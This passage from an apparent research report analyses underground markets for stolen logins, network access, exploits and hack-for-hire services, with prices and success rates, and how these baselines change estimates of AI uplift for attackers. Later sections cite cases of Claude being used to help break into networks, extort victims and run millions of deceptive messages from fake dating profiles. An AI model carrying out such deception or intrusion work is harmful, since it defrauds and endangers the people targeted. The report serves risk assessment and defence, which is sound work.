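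Access to far fewer networks than logs is for sale publicly. Rapid7 found 530 listings on five forums in six months. ZeroFox, another security company, reports that public listings fell between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. It thinks the market has probably matured rather than shrunk, and notes that some ransomware groups buy access directly. This may be right, but researchers can't see private deals, so they couldn't easily tell a move to private sales from a real decline. Public sales continue, though. Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that offers of access dominated the underground posts it tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

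If the best access now goes to brokers' regular customers, an established gang could buy good access easily, while a newcomer would have to choose from what is left on the public market. Estimates based on public prices would then understate how much a model that helps people break in adds for the newcomer.

### Exploits for known flaws

The most detailed study of exploit prices is fairly old. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, examined a Russian forum's records from 2010 to 2017, after spending about six months gaining admission. Sellers there usually identified an exploit by the public catalogue number of the flaw it attacked, so that buyers could check what they were getting. Allodi searched for these numbers and left out sellers whom the forum had banned or labelled as cheats. The search found 89 exploits for 57 different flaws in software from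 Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle. Sellers offered them in 38 packages of three kinds:

| Package | What the buyer gets | Packages | Median price | Mean price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone exploit | Code to build into the buyer's own attack | 26 | $3,000 | $2,973 | $100 to $8,000 |
| Malware package | An exploit already built into a tool for installing malware | 6 | $1,250 | $1,735 | $420 to $4,000 |
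| Exploit kit | Temporary use of a web server that attacks its visitors | 6 | $400 | $694 | $150 to $2,000 |

The kits cost the least, even though they did the most for the buyer. A typical kit contained seven exploits, while most other packages contained one. Kits were cheap because attackers rented them, usually for a few weeks, and their prices fell over the period. An unskilled attacker could therefore rent a nearly complete tool for less than the price of a standalone exploit.

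Prices also depended on the software. Exploits for Microsoft Office had a median price of $4,000. The five for Oracle's Java had a median price of $25, but one cost $5,000, which raised the mean to $1,020. Java exploits quickly became cheaper as they aged, while those for Microsoft and Adobe software mostly kept their value. Allodi had to estimate these prices by dividing the price of a package equally among its exploits.

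Exploits and hacking tools cost less on forums that are easier to join. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) collected the prices that people mentioned on such forums. The median was $100 and the maximum $4,400, compared with $2,000 and $8,000 on the market Allodi studied. This is probably because the stricter market attracted more mature products, while sellers on the other forums often repackaged existing ones.

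Allodi also tested whether trade on the forum was connected to real attacks, using the security company Symantec's records of flaws criminals had exploited on a large scale. Of 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 targeted flaws in those records. An exploit was more likely to target a recorded flaw if its package was cheap and had attracted a lot of discussion. In the regression, halving a package's price was associated with roughly double the odds of large-scale use.

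This is a correlation, and only 12 of the exploits were missing from Symantec's records. People who pay $8,000 for an exploit may use it sparingly to keep security companies from noticing it, which would produce the same pattern. But if lower prices lead to more attacks, it shouldn't matter whether an exploit is cheap because a seller cut the price or because a model wrote it. A model could then do considerable harm just by making exploits cheaper, even if attackers could already buy every exploit it wrote.

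A model may also be faster than the market. Half of the new exploits in Allodi's data took more than 93 days to reach the forum after the flaw became public. In the third quarter of 2026, by Rapid7's count, attackers were exploiting new serious flaws after an average of three days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Allodi's measures when exploits went on sale and Rapid7's measures when someone first used one. Still, if an attacker waited three months for a seller, many victims would already have fixed the flaw. The older market rarely supplied exploits as quickly as a model that can write one within hours of an announcement.

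Even so, exploits seem to matter less than logins in ordinary attacks. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* attributes 43.9% of attacks to valid accounts without multi-factor authentication and 7% to exploited flaws. If an analyst can study the market baseline for only one input, credentials are probably the best choice.

### Previously unknown flaws

Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. No fix exists for them, so an exploit can work even against a careful victim. The forum in Allodi's study didn't focus on zero-days. In a preliminary sample of 50 posts, only one advertised one, and there was no sign that anyone had bought it.

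Allodi notes that most claims about zero-day prices are unverified and vary widely. Legal payments give some idea of the range. Companies pay researchers who report unknown flaws, and most of the rewards for Google's Chrome browser that Allodi cites were $1,000 or less. Many exploits for known flaws are priced higher, but turning a reported flaw into a finished attack takes much more work. By contrast, the exploit broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2.5 million in 2019 for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner.

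At prices like Zerodium's, only states and perhaps the richest criminal groups could buy exploits for unknown flaws. If a model could find and exploit such flaws, other attackers would have no affordable substitute, so the usual estimate of its uplift would be about right for them. But many of these attackers could buy the logs, ordinary accounts or known-flaw exploits they need for less than the price of a laptop.

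### The prices side by side

Almost all the prices below are asking prices, and they come from different years and markets. They leave out failed purchases and the cost of getting into a market, so they are lower than the real cost of a working input.

| Input | Price | Date | Source | Step replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infostealer rental | $125 to $200 a month | 2022 | Nurmi and colleagues | Writing the malware |
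| Infostealer log | Median $5; 91% between $1 and $20 | 2019 to 2022 | Nurmi and colleagues | Phishing or infecting a victim |
| Infostealer log, newly listed | Mean $21 offered, $26 sold | 2021 | Campobasso and Allodi | Phishing or infecting a victim |
| Infostealer log | Typically about $10 | First half of 2025 | Rapid7 | Phishing or infecting a victim |
| Single account | Median $7; 91% between $1 and $30 | 2021 to 2022 | Nurmi and colleagues | Phishing, then sorting and checking logins |
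| Network access | Most under $1,000; mean about $2,700 | Second half of 2024 | SecurityBrief US | Breaking into the network |
| Network access | Mean $113,275; about $6,400 on one forum | Second half of 2025 | Rapid7 | Breaking into the network, sometimes also gaining wider control |
| Exploit or hacking tool, easier-entry forums | Median $100; $1 to $4,400 | Published 2023 | *Cream Skimming the Underground* | Writing the code |
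| Standalone exploit for a known flaw | Median $3,000; $100 to $8,000 | 2010 to 2017 | Allodi | Writing the exploit |
| Exploit kit rental | Median $400; $150 to $2,000 | 2010 to 2017 | Allodi | Writing the exploits and setting up the server that delivers them |

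## What cannot be bought, and what a purchase really costs

The usual estimate of uplift is most accurate when an attacker can't buy an input, or when a working one costs far more than its list price.

### What criminals could buy on eight markets

The broadest evidence on what is for sale comes from van Wegberg and colleagues, whose data cover 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. To find out what a criminal would need to buy, they broke eight ways of making money from cybercrime, such as extortion and selling stolen card details, into 13 components. They then trained a program to sort the listings.

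Sellers offered ten of the 13 components:

| Component | Listings | Revenue | What sold best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,000 | Stolen card details, guides to making money |
| Websites | 664 | $286,000 | Web development, proxies, access to hacked computers |
| Email | 550 | $97,000 | Address lists, some with personal details; spam services |
| Phone | 261 | $75,000 | Phone numbers, hacked phone accounts, ways around phone security |
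| Malware | 310 | $58,000 | Ransomware |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 | Ready-made botnets and tutorials |
| Exploits | 115 | $18,000 | Exploits for Microsoft Office and browsers |
| Remote access tools | 105 | $16,000 | Generic tools |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $13,000 | Apps that record typing or imitate a bank |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 | Rented servers |

The researchers found no listings for the other three: malicious JavaScript, fake fields that malware inserts into a bank's web page, and customer support for victims of extortion and scams.

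These sales to other criminals came to about $8.5 million, and cash-out accounted for 93% of that. The other nine components brought in only about $610,000 over six years and eight markets. The true figures are probably higher, because van Wegberg and colleagues counted customer reviews and not every buyer leaves one. For the largest market, they estimated sales of $223 million across all goods, including drugs, while deposits were about $450 million according to a US court filing. Even if they missed half the sales, exploit sellers would have earned only about $35,000 in total.

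The size of the cash-out category is weak evidence that attackers can easily buy the last step of a fraud, because its best-selling goods were stolen card details. These are of little use to someone who has diverted a company's $200,000 payment. That person needs a bank account that can receive the money and people to move it on. The category also included some bank logins and currency exchange services, but the data don't show whether these could handle such a sum.

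Other components were also sold only in limited forms. For example, scammers want people who will phone victims and deceive them, but sellers in the phone category mostly helped set up the lines. The median exploit listing cost about $5, compared with $3,000 for a standalone exploit on the vetted forum that Allodi studied. Van Wegberg and colleagues think the valuable exploits were sold privately or on specialised markets.

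"Plug and Prey? Measuring the Commoditization of Cybercrime via Online Anonymous Markets" concludes that commoditisation, the turning of criminal skills into standard goods, is "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed". Part of its argument concerns ransomware, which the FBI estimated had earned more than $1 billion in 2016. The parts for a ransomware operation all seemed to be for sale. If buying them were enough, such profits should have attracted many newcomers and sent sales of the parts soaring. Monthly revenue outside cash-out did triple between 2013 and 2017, but only from about $5,000 to $15,000. The paper's inference that something important was still hard to buy seems plausible, though newcomers may have bought their parts elsewhere.

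### Why standard goods sell openly

Transaction cost economics explains much of this pattern by how closely a good is tied to one buyer. Someone with an infostealer log from a random computer could sell it to any of hundreds of buyers, and a buyer who dislikes one seller's logs can switch to another seller. Neither side depends on the other, so strangers can trade through an open market.

By contrast, a hacker who spends a week breaking into one particular finance clerk's mailbox has a single customer, who might then refuse to pay. If the customer pays in advance, the hacker might do nothing. According to the theory, people make such deals only with some protection, such as a trusted go-between, or within small groups whose members know each other.

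The markets did carry some custom work. Van Wegberg and colleagues counted 6,310 listings that a seller had created for one buyer, which brought in $5.8 million. But many of these may have been ordinary goods in unusual quantities, and the category also includes things like plane tickets, so these listings are weak evidence against the theory.

If the theory is broadly right, AI models may add the most for inputs that markets are least likely to supply. A model can write a message for one particular clerk almost as cheaply as a generic one, and the work doesn't need another customer to be worth doing. For custom inputs like this, a comparison group without purchases may be fairly realistic.

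### Forums and messaging channels

Anonymous markets account for only part of the trade. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that these markets are poorly suited to subscriptions, profit-sharing schemes and goods that buyers need to search through. The data also omit most non-English sales and privately arranged deals.

In *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum*, Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán (2021) looked for the missing trade on a large, open English-language forum. They classified the opening posts of 1.1 million discussions held in its market section from 2007 to 2018. About 16% offered or asked for a criminal service, and that share stayed roughly level. They found enough posts to study only nine of the 28 types of service known from earlier research. More than 60% of the posts about services were for botnets, fake online popularity, or web traffic,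 which includes attacks that flood a site.

The missing types included several that would help with invoice fraud, such as choosing targets, supplying personal profiles and recruiting people to move stolen money. But the researchers identified the types from a random sample of 12,000 posts, about 1% of the total. A service with a hundred posts on the forum would have had about a one in three chance of not appearing in that sample. A missing service was therefore rare, but it may still have been for sale.

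For each type of service, at least half the sellers asked customers to continue in private. Researchers can't see what happened next, and some sellers may have agreed to custom work they never advertised.

Messaging channels seem to have filled some of the gaps. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) examines 1,116,071 messages from 167 criminal communities on a messaging app, and about 19% of the messages advertise infrastructure, such as hosting that tolerates crime. The paper doesn't measure sales, and one group posted more than half of the advertisements. Still, van Wegberg and colleagues found only 20 hosting listings in six years, so a researcher who relied on their data would badly underestimate how much hosting is on offer today.

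These goods may be of low quality. *Where is Dmitry going?* (2024) examines how buyers and sellers establish trust in 543 mostly Russian-speaking groups and channels, and concludes that this environment is much less mature than traditional criminal markets. Someone who found these channels by following links from well-known ones might get help with low-value crime at most.

### From list price to real cost

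When an input is for sale, the real cost of one that works is:

real cost = (b + h) / q + F / N

Here b is the list price and h is the cost of handling each purchase, such as the time spent negotiating, sorting and testing. The chance that a purchase works is q. F is the one-off cost of entering the market, and N is the number of working inputs the attacker eventually gets from it.

Suppose that a file costs $5, handling it costs $2, half of purchases work, and entering the market costs $1,000, mostly in time. The buyer needs two purchases on average for each working file, which comes to $14. For someone who wants ten working files, entry adds $100 per file, so the real cost of each is $114. For someone who wants 10,000, entry adds only 10 cents per file, so the real cost is $14.10.

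This difference can completely change a model's uplift. In the earlier example, a file on an employee cost $40 to compile by hand and $0.50 with a model. If $5 were the full cost of buying one, the model would save everybody $4.50. With the real costs, the result depends on how many files the attacker needs:

| Illustrative figures | Needs 10 files | Needs 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Real cost of buying | $114 | $14.10 |
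| Cheapest way without a model | $40, by hand | $14.10, by buying |
| Saving from the model | $39.50 | $13.60 |

The usual comparison with manual research is right for the novice, who wouldn't buy, but it overstates the saving almost threefold for the professional because he would. With these figures, buying becomes cheaper than working by hand at about 39 files.

The entry cost matters only until the attacker has paid it. A small-time fraudster who already belongs to a market can get each additional file for $14, and will buy there even if they need only ten. Two people with the same skills and the same plan can therefore have different baselines if only one of them already belongs to a market. Someone who buys several kinds of goods in one market can also spread the entry cost across them.

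An expected cost can mislead when the buyer has little money. Suppose access to a network costs $1,000 and works half the time, so the expected cost of working access is $2,000. An amateur with $1,000 can try only once and has an even chance of ending up with nothing. A professional who can afford five attempts has a 97% chance that at least one will work.

### Dishonest sellers

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio argue that cheating can ruin an underground market. They studied descriptions of chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and passwords. The channels were full of "rippers", sellers who took the money and delivered nothing. The argument builds on economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, in which the seller knows whether a car is bad and the buyer doesn't.

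Suppose the quality of goods, v, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above v, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5v. If buyers can't see it, then at any price p, only sellers whose goods are worth less than p will sell. The average quality is then p/2, so buyers will pay at most 0.75p, which is less than p. Nobody trades at any price, even though buyers would pay enough for every item if they could see its quality.

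This argument applies well to stolen data, because a seller can sell the same password to ten people, who then race to use it. A buyer could shut the others out by changing the password, but that would usually alert the victim.

Herley and Florêncio illustrate how common cheating might be with a hypothetical market in which a stolen card costs $3.50, a working one yields $35 and buyers expect to double their money. A buyer then needs an average return of $7 per card, so only one card in five has to work, and the other four could be fakes. In the formula, q would be 0.2 and each working card would cost $17.50 before handling, five times the list price.

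The answer in this illustration depends heavily on the assumed profit. If buyers wanted six times their money back, 60% of the cards would have to work. Low prices could also reflect the labour and danger of turning a card into cash, which the calculation leaves out. The paper cites one direct measurement, which found that 22% of the card numbers posted on one channel failed a simple arithmetic check that every real card passes.

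Herley and Florêncio had no record of a completed sale and believed that most serious trade took place elsewhere. Later evidence shows that some open markets work. Van Wegberg and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of reviewed transactions, and Campobasso and Allodi watched infostealer logs sell every day. These markets protected buyers better than the chat channels, where a seller with a bad reputation could start again under a new name.

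The more lasting part of the argument is that cheating costs some buyers much more than others. Herley and Florêncio describe two tiers of criminals. Gangs and regular partners deal with people they know and are rarely cheated, while newcomers have to trade with strangers. A professional therefore has a higher q as well as a larger N.

Part of a newcomer's entry cost may be the money lost while looking for an honest seller. If one seller in five is honest and each test purchase costs $7 with handling, a newcomer will lose about $28 on average before finding one. That is a minor expense if the seller then stays reliable and has plenty to sell. But if the test purchases are network access at $1,000 each, the average loss is $4,000, which few amateurs could afford. Cheating by sellers is therefore a much greater barrier to buying expensive inputs than cheap ones.

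### How often stolen passwords work

For passwords, researchers can test q without buying anything. Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017), in *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, compared stolen passwords with those on the victims' Google accounts. The match rate was 7% for passwords from data breaches, about 12% for those captured by keyloggers, and 25% for phished passwords. Keyloggers record what a victim types, so they resemble infostealers.

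At a match rate of 7%, a working password costs about 14 times as much as each password purchased. At 25%, it costs four times as much. A password that doesn't match may still work on the site it came from, because most of these passwords came from other websites and the test measures only how often they open the victim's email, which is the access an invoice fraudster wants. Google also checks the location and device of each login, so even a matching password might not be enough.

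A university test had similar results. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023), in *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*, guessed the passwords of 32% of accounts whose university email address appeared in a data breach. When only the username matched, the rate was 6.5%. Many accounts stayed vulnerable for years, so an old password may still work. But a fraudster can't use the rate for matched accounts to predict whether a particular clerk will be in the data.

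A low success rate matters less when testing is cheap. According to Cloudflare's *Password reuse is rampant*, bots make 95% of login attempts that use leaked passwords, and they can test thousands of combinations in seconds. If a leaked password costs one cent to buy and test, and 7% work, a working one costs about 14 cents, less than the 30 cents per click for model-written phishing in the TU Berlin experiment. For attackers who will accept any victim, phishing with a model may add little to what they can already do with leaked passwords.

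Handling other goods can take more skill, although sellers sometimes help. In *DarkGram*, a quarter of the posts that shared stolen logins included instructions, some of which explained step by step how to use the data. *Stolen account credentials* (2019) finds that three types of platform differ in their average asking prices, rules and after-sale services. A researcher who takes a price from this or any similar survey would therefore also need to know what the seller does when a password fails.

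### Hiring someone to break into a chosen account

Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019), in *Hack for Hire*, tested a custom purchase by posing as customers. They worked with Google to create fictional people with Gmail accounts, websites and colleagues or relatives. They then contacted 27 services that claimed to break into email accounts:

| What happened | Services |
|---|---|
| Never replied | 10 |
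| Refused the job | 9 |
| Took the job but did nothing (scams) | 3 |
| Attacked the account but never got in | 2 |
| Got into an account | 3 |

One of the scams was a web page with a progress bar. When the bar reached 100%, the page displayed a request for payment to decrypt the password, though nobody had tried to log in.

Only 11% of the services got in, but most failures took the researchers' time rather than their money, because the services that attacked and failed didn't ask for payment. Dividing the price by 0.11 would therefore greatly exaggerate the cost of getting in. When a seller charges only for success, the buyer pays the price (b) once and the handling cost (h) for every attempt, so the expected cost is b + h/q, where q is the success rate. The four successful break-ins cost $383 on average. If approaching each service takes an hour of a fraudster's time at $10 an hour, the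 expected cost is about $473.

The advertised prices for those four jobs averaged $299. One service advertised $123 but charged $383. Prices often rose when the hacker found that the account also required a code from the victim's phone.

A returning customer could skip the unreliable services, but even the three that broke into any accounts succeeded in only four of seven jobs. That rate is hard to interpret because the researchers also played the victims. They sometimes clicked the links and handed over the phone codes, and sometimes held back to see how the hacker would respond. According to Google's records, the three services produced a valid phone code for only 34% of the real accounts they attacked.

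Hiring a hacker to break into a chosen mailbox cost more than 70 times as much as a typical $5 infostealer log, as the theory about custom goods would predict. Almost all the services that attempted an attack used phishing, which a model can also help with. For an attacker who must get into one particular mailbox, the alternative to a model is a service that costs hundreds of dollars and often fails, so the model could save them a lot. But a single model-written email isn't equivalent to that service, because the hired hackers persisted for up to 25 days and some adapted their methods when a phone code stopped them.

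Several hackers also asked the customer for the victim's phone number or the name of a colleague. Only one service found such details on the victim's website without asking. A customer may therefore need to gather basic information about the victim before buying the break-in.

The study is several years old and covers only Gmail and services that advertise openly. Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* describes one group that targeted journalists, politicians across Europe and ordinary citizens. Customers with more money or better contacts may have had better options than the 27 services in the study.

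### Escrow, reputation and seizures

Escrow reduces the cost of failed purchases because the buyer pays a third party, who releases the money only once the goods arrive. Four of the five services that attacked in Mirian and colleagues' study said they could work with a "guarantor" of this kind. If escrow always returned the money for failed purchases, the $5 file with $2 of handling would cost $9 before entry instead of $14.

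This protection is incomplete. A guarantor can easily see that a file has arrived but may not be able to tell whether the seller has also sold it to others. Reviews help too, but Mirian and colleagues warn that sellers may delete bad ones or post fake praise. Market operators can also steal the money they hold (an exit scam), as happened on one of the eight markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied.

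Entry costs are harder to measure. Allodi needed about six months to get into one forum, but researchers can't commit crimes to prove themselves, as criminals can. Open forums and channels are much easier to join. Some of that advantage may be lost if their sellers are less reliable or their goods are worse, because a lower F then comes with a lower q.

When police close a market, its customers lose their accounts, their reputations and any money in escrow, and they may have to pay the entry cost again elsewhere. Suppose a newcomer pays $1,000 to enter and gets only two working files before police close the market. Each file has then cost $514 instead of the expected $114. A professional who already has 500 files has paid only $16 for each. Seizures therefore raise the real cost mainly for newcomers.

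The trade continued elsewhere after markets closed, as it did after the seizure of Genesis. Van Wegberg and colleagues found that revenue fell sharply after closures in 2013 and 2014, then recovered on new markets. After the big seizures, Akyazi and colleagues saw no major change in the forum they studied, which suggests that the displaced sellers didn't move there.

### The risk of exposure to the police

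Every purchase also involves someone who could expose the buyer. Herley and Florêncio point out that if researchers can easily join an open market, so can the police, who can pose as customers or sellers and follow the money. In the hack-for-hire study, one service sent an announcement that exposed the email addresses of 44 other buyers. Mirian and colleagues also note that under US law, paying for a break-in could count as conspiracy or as aiding the crime, so a buyer could be guilty without touching the victim's account.

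The formula can include this risk. If r is the chance that a purchase leads to arrest and L is what an arrest would cost the buyer, the real cost becomes:

real cost = (b + h + rL) / q + F / N

The risk of arrest belongs inside the brackets because a failed purchase can also expose the buyer. Suppose the chance of arrest is one in 10,000 per purchase and the buyer values avoiding arrest at $50,000. This adds $5 to each purchase, as much as the file itself costs. With the other figures unchanged, the cost per working file before entry rises from $14 to $24. The chance of arrest and the $50,000 are both guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the chance were one in 1,000, the cost would be $114.

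An attacker who uses a model instead of a seller can avoid this risk. If the model runs on the attacker's own computer, like those in the TU Berlin experiment, there is no seller for the police to arrest or customer list to seize. A model hosted by a company gives the attacker less protection, because the company may keep records of requests, close accounts or report users. This difference could matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, but an uplift study that measures only success and time would not capture it.

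Attackers probably differ in how much they care about the risk. Some people would commit fraud from home but would never contact a criminal seller, whatever the price. For them, the market baseline is the same as the no-model baseline, and a private model might be the only help they would accept. Herley and Florêncio suspect that many newcomers to cybercrime are hard to deter because they accept low pay and high risk for a small chance of getting rich. Such a newcomer might ignore the rL term and buy from the first seller who replies.

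## How criminals combine AI models with bought inputs

If criminals mostly use models in place of purchases, uplift estimates that use web search as the baseline are too high for attackers who buy. If they mostly use models to get more out of what they buy, those estimates may be too low. Criminals' behavior can help show which is happening, but it is easy to misread. When a fraudster uses a bought password and a model together, that shows only that the fraudster thinks each is worth having alongside the other. The two could still be partial substitutes, as in case A of the worked examples, where the model added less for buyers than for everyone else. When criminals ignore models and keep buying, either the purchase is a better deal or the model can't do the job at all.

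### What forum members say about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads probably had little to do with AI, because the search words included ordinary ones such as "model" and "prompt". A program grouped the threads into 122 topics. The researchers labelled only 11 of these topics as AI topics, and none of the 11 had more than 100 new threads in any month.

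Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand. They chose 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics. A language model identified the other 2,603 as discussions of coding or hacking with AI. The sample therefore leaned heavily towards people trying to write code with models, which makes it more telling that the researchers found so little successful use of them for hacking.

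Criminals used models mainly in businesses that were already automated and earned little from each victim or visitor. The models filled spam websites that earn advertising money, ran social media bots, wrote e-books for sale and chatted with romance scam victims. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of models changing how criminals ran botnets, ransomware or attacks that flood websites with traffic. Skilled programmers saved some time on ordinary coding, but the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners building working tools with criminal chatbots.

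Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* summarises a smaller study that examined 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025 and also found AI use clustered in fraud and scams. Criminologist Benoît Dupont, who co-wrote the study, tentatively expects scammers to profit from AI sooner than malware writers, partly because individuals have less protection than companies. Consistent with this pattern, OpenAI banned accounts in August 2026 that a Cambodian operation had used for romance, investment and fake police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

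Hughes and colleagues attribute the limited uptake partly to cheap existing resources. Beginners got little from coding with a model because they could already find other people's scripts, which are sold on the forums or given away once they become less effective. The researchers add that a new AI tool might cost more to use than an older one that already fits the business.

They also give reasons that have nothing to do with purchases:

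- Someone who can't program often can't spot or fix a model's mistakes.
- Safeguards on the main chatbots add cost and delay.
- Newcomers want the company of other hackers as well as their knowledge.
- Many of these businesses depend more on administration and marketing than on technical skill.

The researchers don't estimate how much each reason matters. Only the scripts are evidence of substitution, and even then forum members may have chosen them because the model's code didn't work. Still, if ordinary forum members already have a collection of scripts, a model's code probably adds less for them than it did for the novices in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, who otherwise had only the internet.

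Criminals replaced some ready-made material, mainly text and images, with a model's output, but they also combined the two. Spam publishers put model-written articles into ready-made website templates, and some romance scammers gave a model existing photos and videos to use in its chats. A model can easily write a new message for each victim, but in 2025 it may have been harder to generate a consistent set of convincing pictures of one person. A scammer could therefore have stopped buying conversation scripts but kept buying photos.

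Hughes and colleagues say their forum data offer little direct insight into corporate fraud, which includes the invoice fraud in the earlier examples. They studied forums that anyone can join, not closed groups. They argue that if AI were making a big difference elsewhere, tools and tutorials would have spread to these forums too. That seems reasonable for techniques that criminals profit from sharing, but a gang with an effective method of defrauding companies has good reason to keep it secret.

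Forum data can also miss AI used to make a product. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a ransomware seller who relied on the company's model, Claude, to write the ransomware. To a customer, the ransomware would look like any other ready-made tool. The customer would get uplift from a model without using one, and a researcher reading the forum might count the sale as evidence that criminals still prefer ready-made tools to AI.

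The findings also concern older models. Forum members complained about having to correct a model's code, but by April 2026 an AI agent could solve the RAND trial's hacking challenges in under an hour with almost no human help, so a beginner might now get working code where one in 2024 did not. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight saw a 67% jump in criminals' talk about AI agents, though talk is weak evidence of use. Other limits may have lasted longer because they don't depend on how good the models are. For example, romance scammers complained that too many people were running the same scam and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots.

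### Models at work on stolen data

AI companies can see some things that forum researchers can't, because attackers' requests pass through their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table combines three of these cases with two from Anthropic's 2025 report. The last column gives an alternative that Anthropic did not measure but that an uplift estimate would need to consider.

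| Case | Input | Where it came from | What the model did | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log sorting (2025) | Infostealer logs | Not stated | Sorted the websites each victim used and built a profile | Buying accounts that a seller has already sorted |
| Data extortion (2025) | Network access | Apparently the attacker's own scanning | Helped break in, picked out valuable files and set the ransom | Buying access from a broker |
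| Extortion collective (2026) | Logins and access tokens | Mostly the attackers' own harvesting and phishing | Searched networks and copied data | A skilled crew with the same logins |
| Political lookup service (2026) | Leaked personal records | Partly the attacker's own break-ins; the rest not stated | Helped build software to search and combine the records | An existing search service for leaked data |
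| Dating apps (2026) | People to make video calls | Hired workers | Ran conversations for thousands of fake profiles | Human staff for every conversation |

Only the dating apps clearly involved a bought input. In the other cases, the attackers stole the material themselves or Anthropic doesn't say how they got it. These cases are therefore good examples of criminals using models on stolen data, but weak evidence of how often criminals use models on data they bought.

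These cases can still show what a model does once an attacker has an input, since a stolen login works the same way whoever stole it. In one attack by the extortion collective, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The model looks like a complement to the token here, because the token let the attacker in and the model could then help with the work that an access broker leaves to the buyer. But we can't say how much the model added without knowing whether a skilled person with the same token would have taken four hours or four weeks.

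A model can also replace bought inputs in the same operation. One member of the collective downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. This search and a similar one for developers' access tokens supplied the logins for most of the confirmed breaches linked to that member, who had little need to buy logins. However, an existing scanning program searched the apps, so it is unclear how many of the logins found depended on the model.

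Using a model to sort logs saves little if the attacker wants only working accounts, since single accounts already sell for a few dollars. But the attacker in Anthropic's case also built profiles of the victims' interests and habits, which sellers of single accounts don't normally provide. Those profiles might make a scam more convincing, so the model could both replace other ways of sorting and make the same log more valuable.

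The dating-app operation shows how a model can replace some hired work while making other hired work more valuable. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The operators also mixed real people they had hired into the app, about one for every three fake profiles. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which made the whole app seem genuine. The operators would have needed many more people to write messages without a model, and because they had one, each video call could help keep up a mostly automated deception. Similarly, some forum members in Hughes and colleagues' study advised charging more for conversations with a real person because so many customers now expected a bot.

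State groups can combine stolen data with models without buying anything. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that took over hotel Wi-Fi systems, using a method that Microsoft had reported in July 2026. The group used stolen guest records as dossiers, combining them with data from guests' devices to choose targets connected to Ukraine. A state with its own hackers could steal the kind of records that a criminal might have had to buy.

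Anthropic's 2026 report defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". To estimate the harm without AI, Anthropic relies on its own judgement that such campaigns would until recently have required many skilled operators. That may well be true of an attacker who does all the work by hand. But a lone attacker with $10,000 could also have bought network access and hired help, and the reports don't consider how much harm that attacker could have done without AI.

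The cases also can't show how common these combinations are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse it detects. Someone building a risk model could use these cases to decide which combinations of AI models and inputs to include, but not to estimate what share of attackers use them.

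### The trade in model access

Attackers can buy access to the model too. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market in stolen accounts, stolen API keys and wrappers. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. A wrapper is a service that passes its customers' requests to a model someone else built. Few of the sellers seem to have trained their own models.

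Rapid7 found that prices varied widely. The cheapest subscriptions started at a few dozen dollars, while professional systems could cost thousands, and many criminals at the low end used free tools or stolen access. Some buyers also pay for expertise. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January 2026 to hire or work with people who can set up AI for others.

Some of these sellers' products add almost nothing to what is available for free. The people behind one much-publicised criminal chatbot told forum members that it ran on a model anyone could use. A study comparing people given this chatbot with people who had no AI might find uplift, but most of it would come from the underlying free model.

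The real-cost formula applies to models as well as to data, because buyers of model access can be cheated. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude. The group sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. An uplift study gives every participant the right model in working order, which some criminals who buy access don't get.

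A stolen key can also make a model cheaper for the attacker than for an honest customer, because the key's owner pays. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have left victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Free use of a model makes little difference for phishing emails that cost 3 cents each, but it matters more for agents that run for weeks. In one of Anthropic's cases, a political hacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European parties, media and other organisations. Bitsight also found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums, according to Pogorelec.

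Stolen keys also reduce a criminal's risk of exposure, because any records kept by the model's host point first to the key's owner. A model developer that relies on its records to deter criminals should therefore consider how easily criminals can buy a stolen key.

### The next-best model

When attackers already have a model, comparing a new model with no model doesn't measure what the new one adds. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can use them for free. Attackers can buy access to other models from resellers. The extra harm from releasing a new model is therefore the attacker's best result with it minus their best result with the older models and purchases they could use instead.

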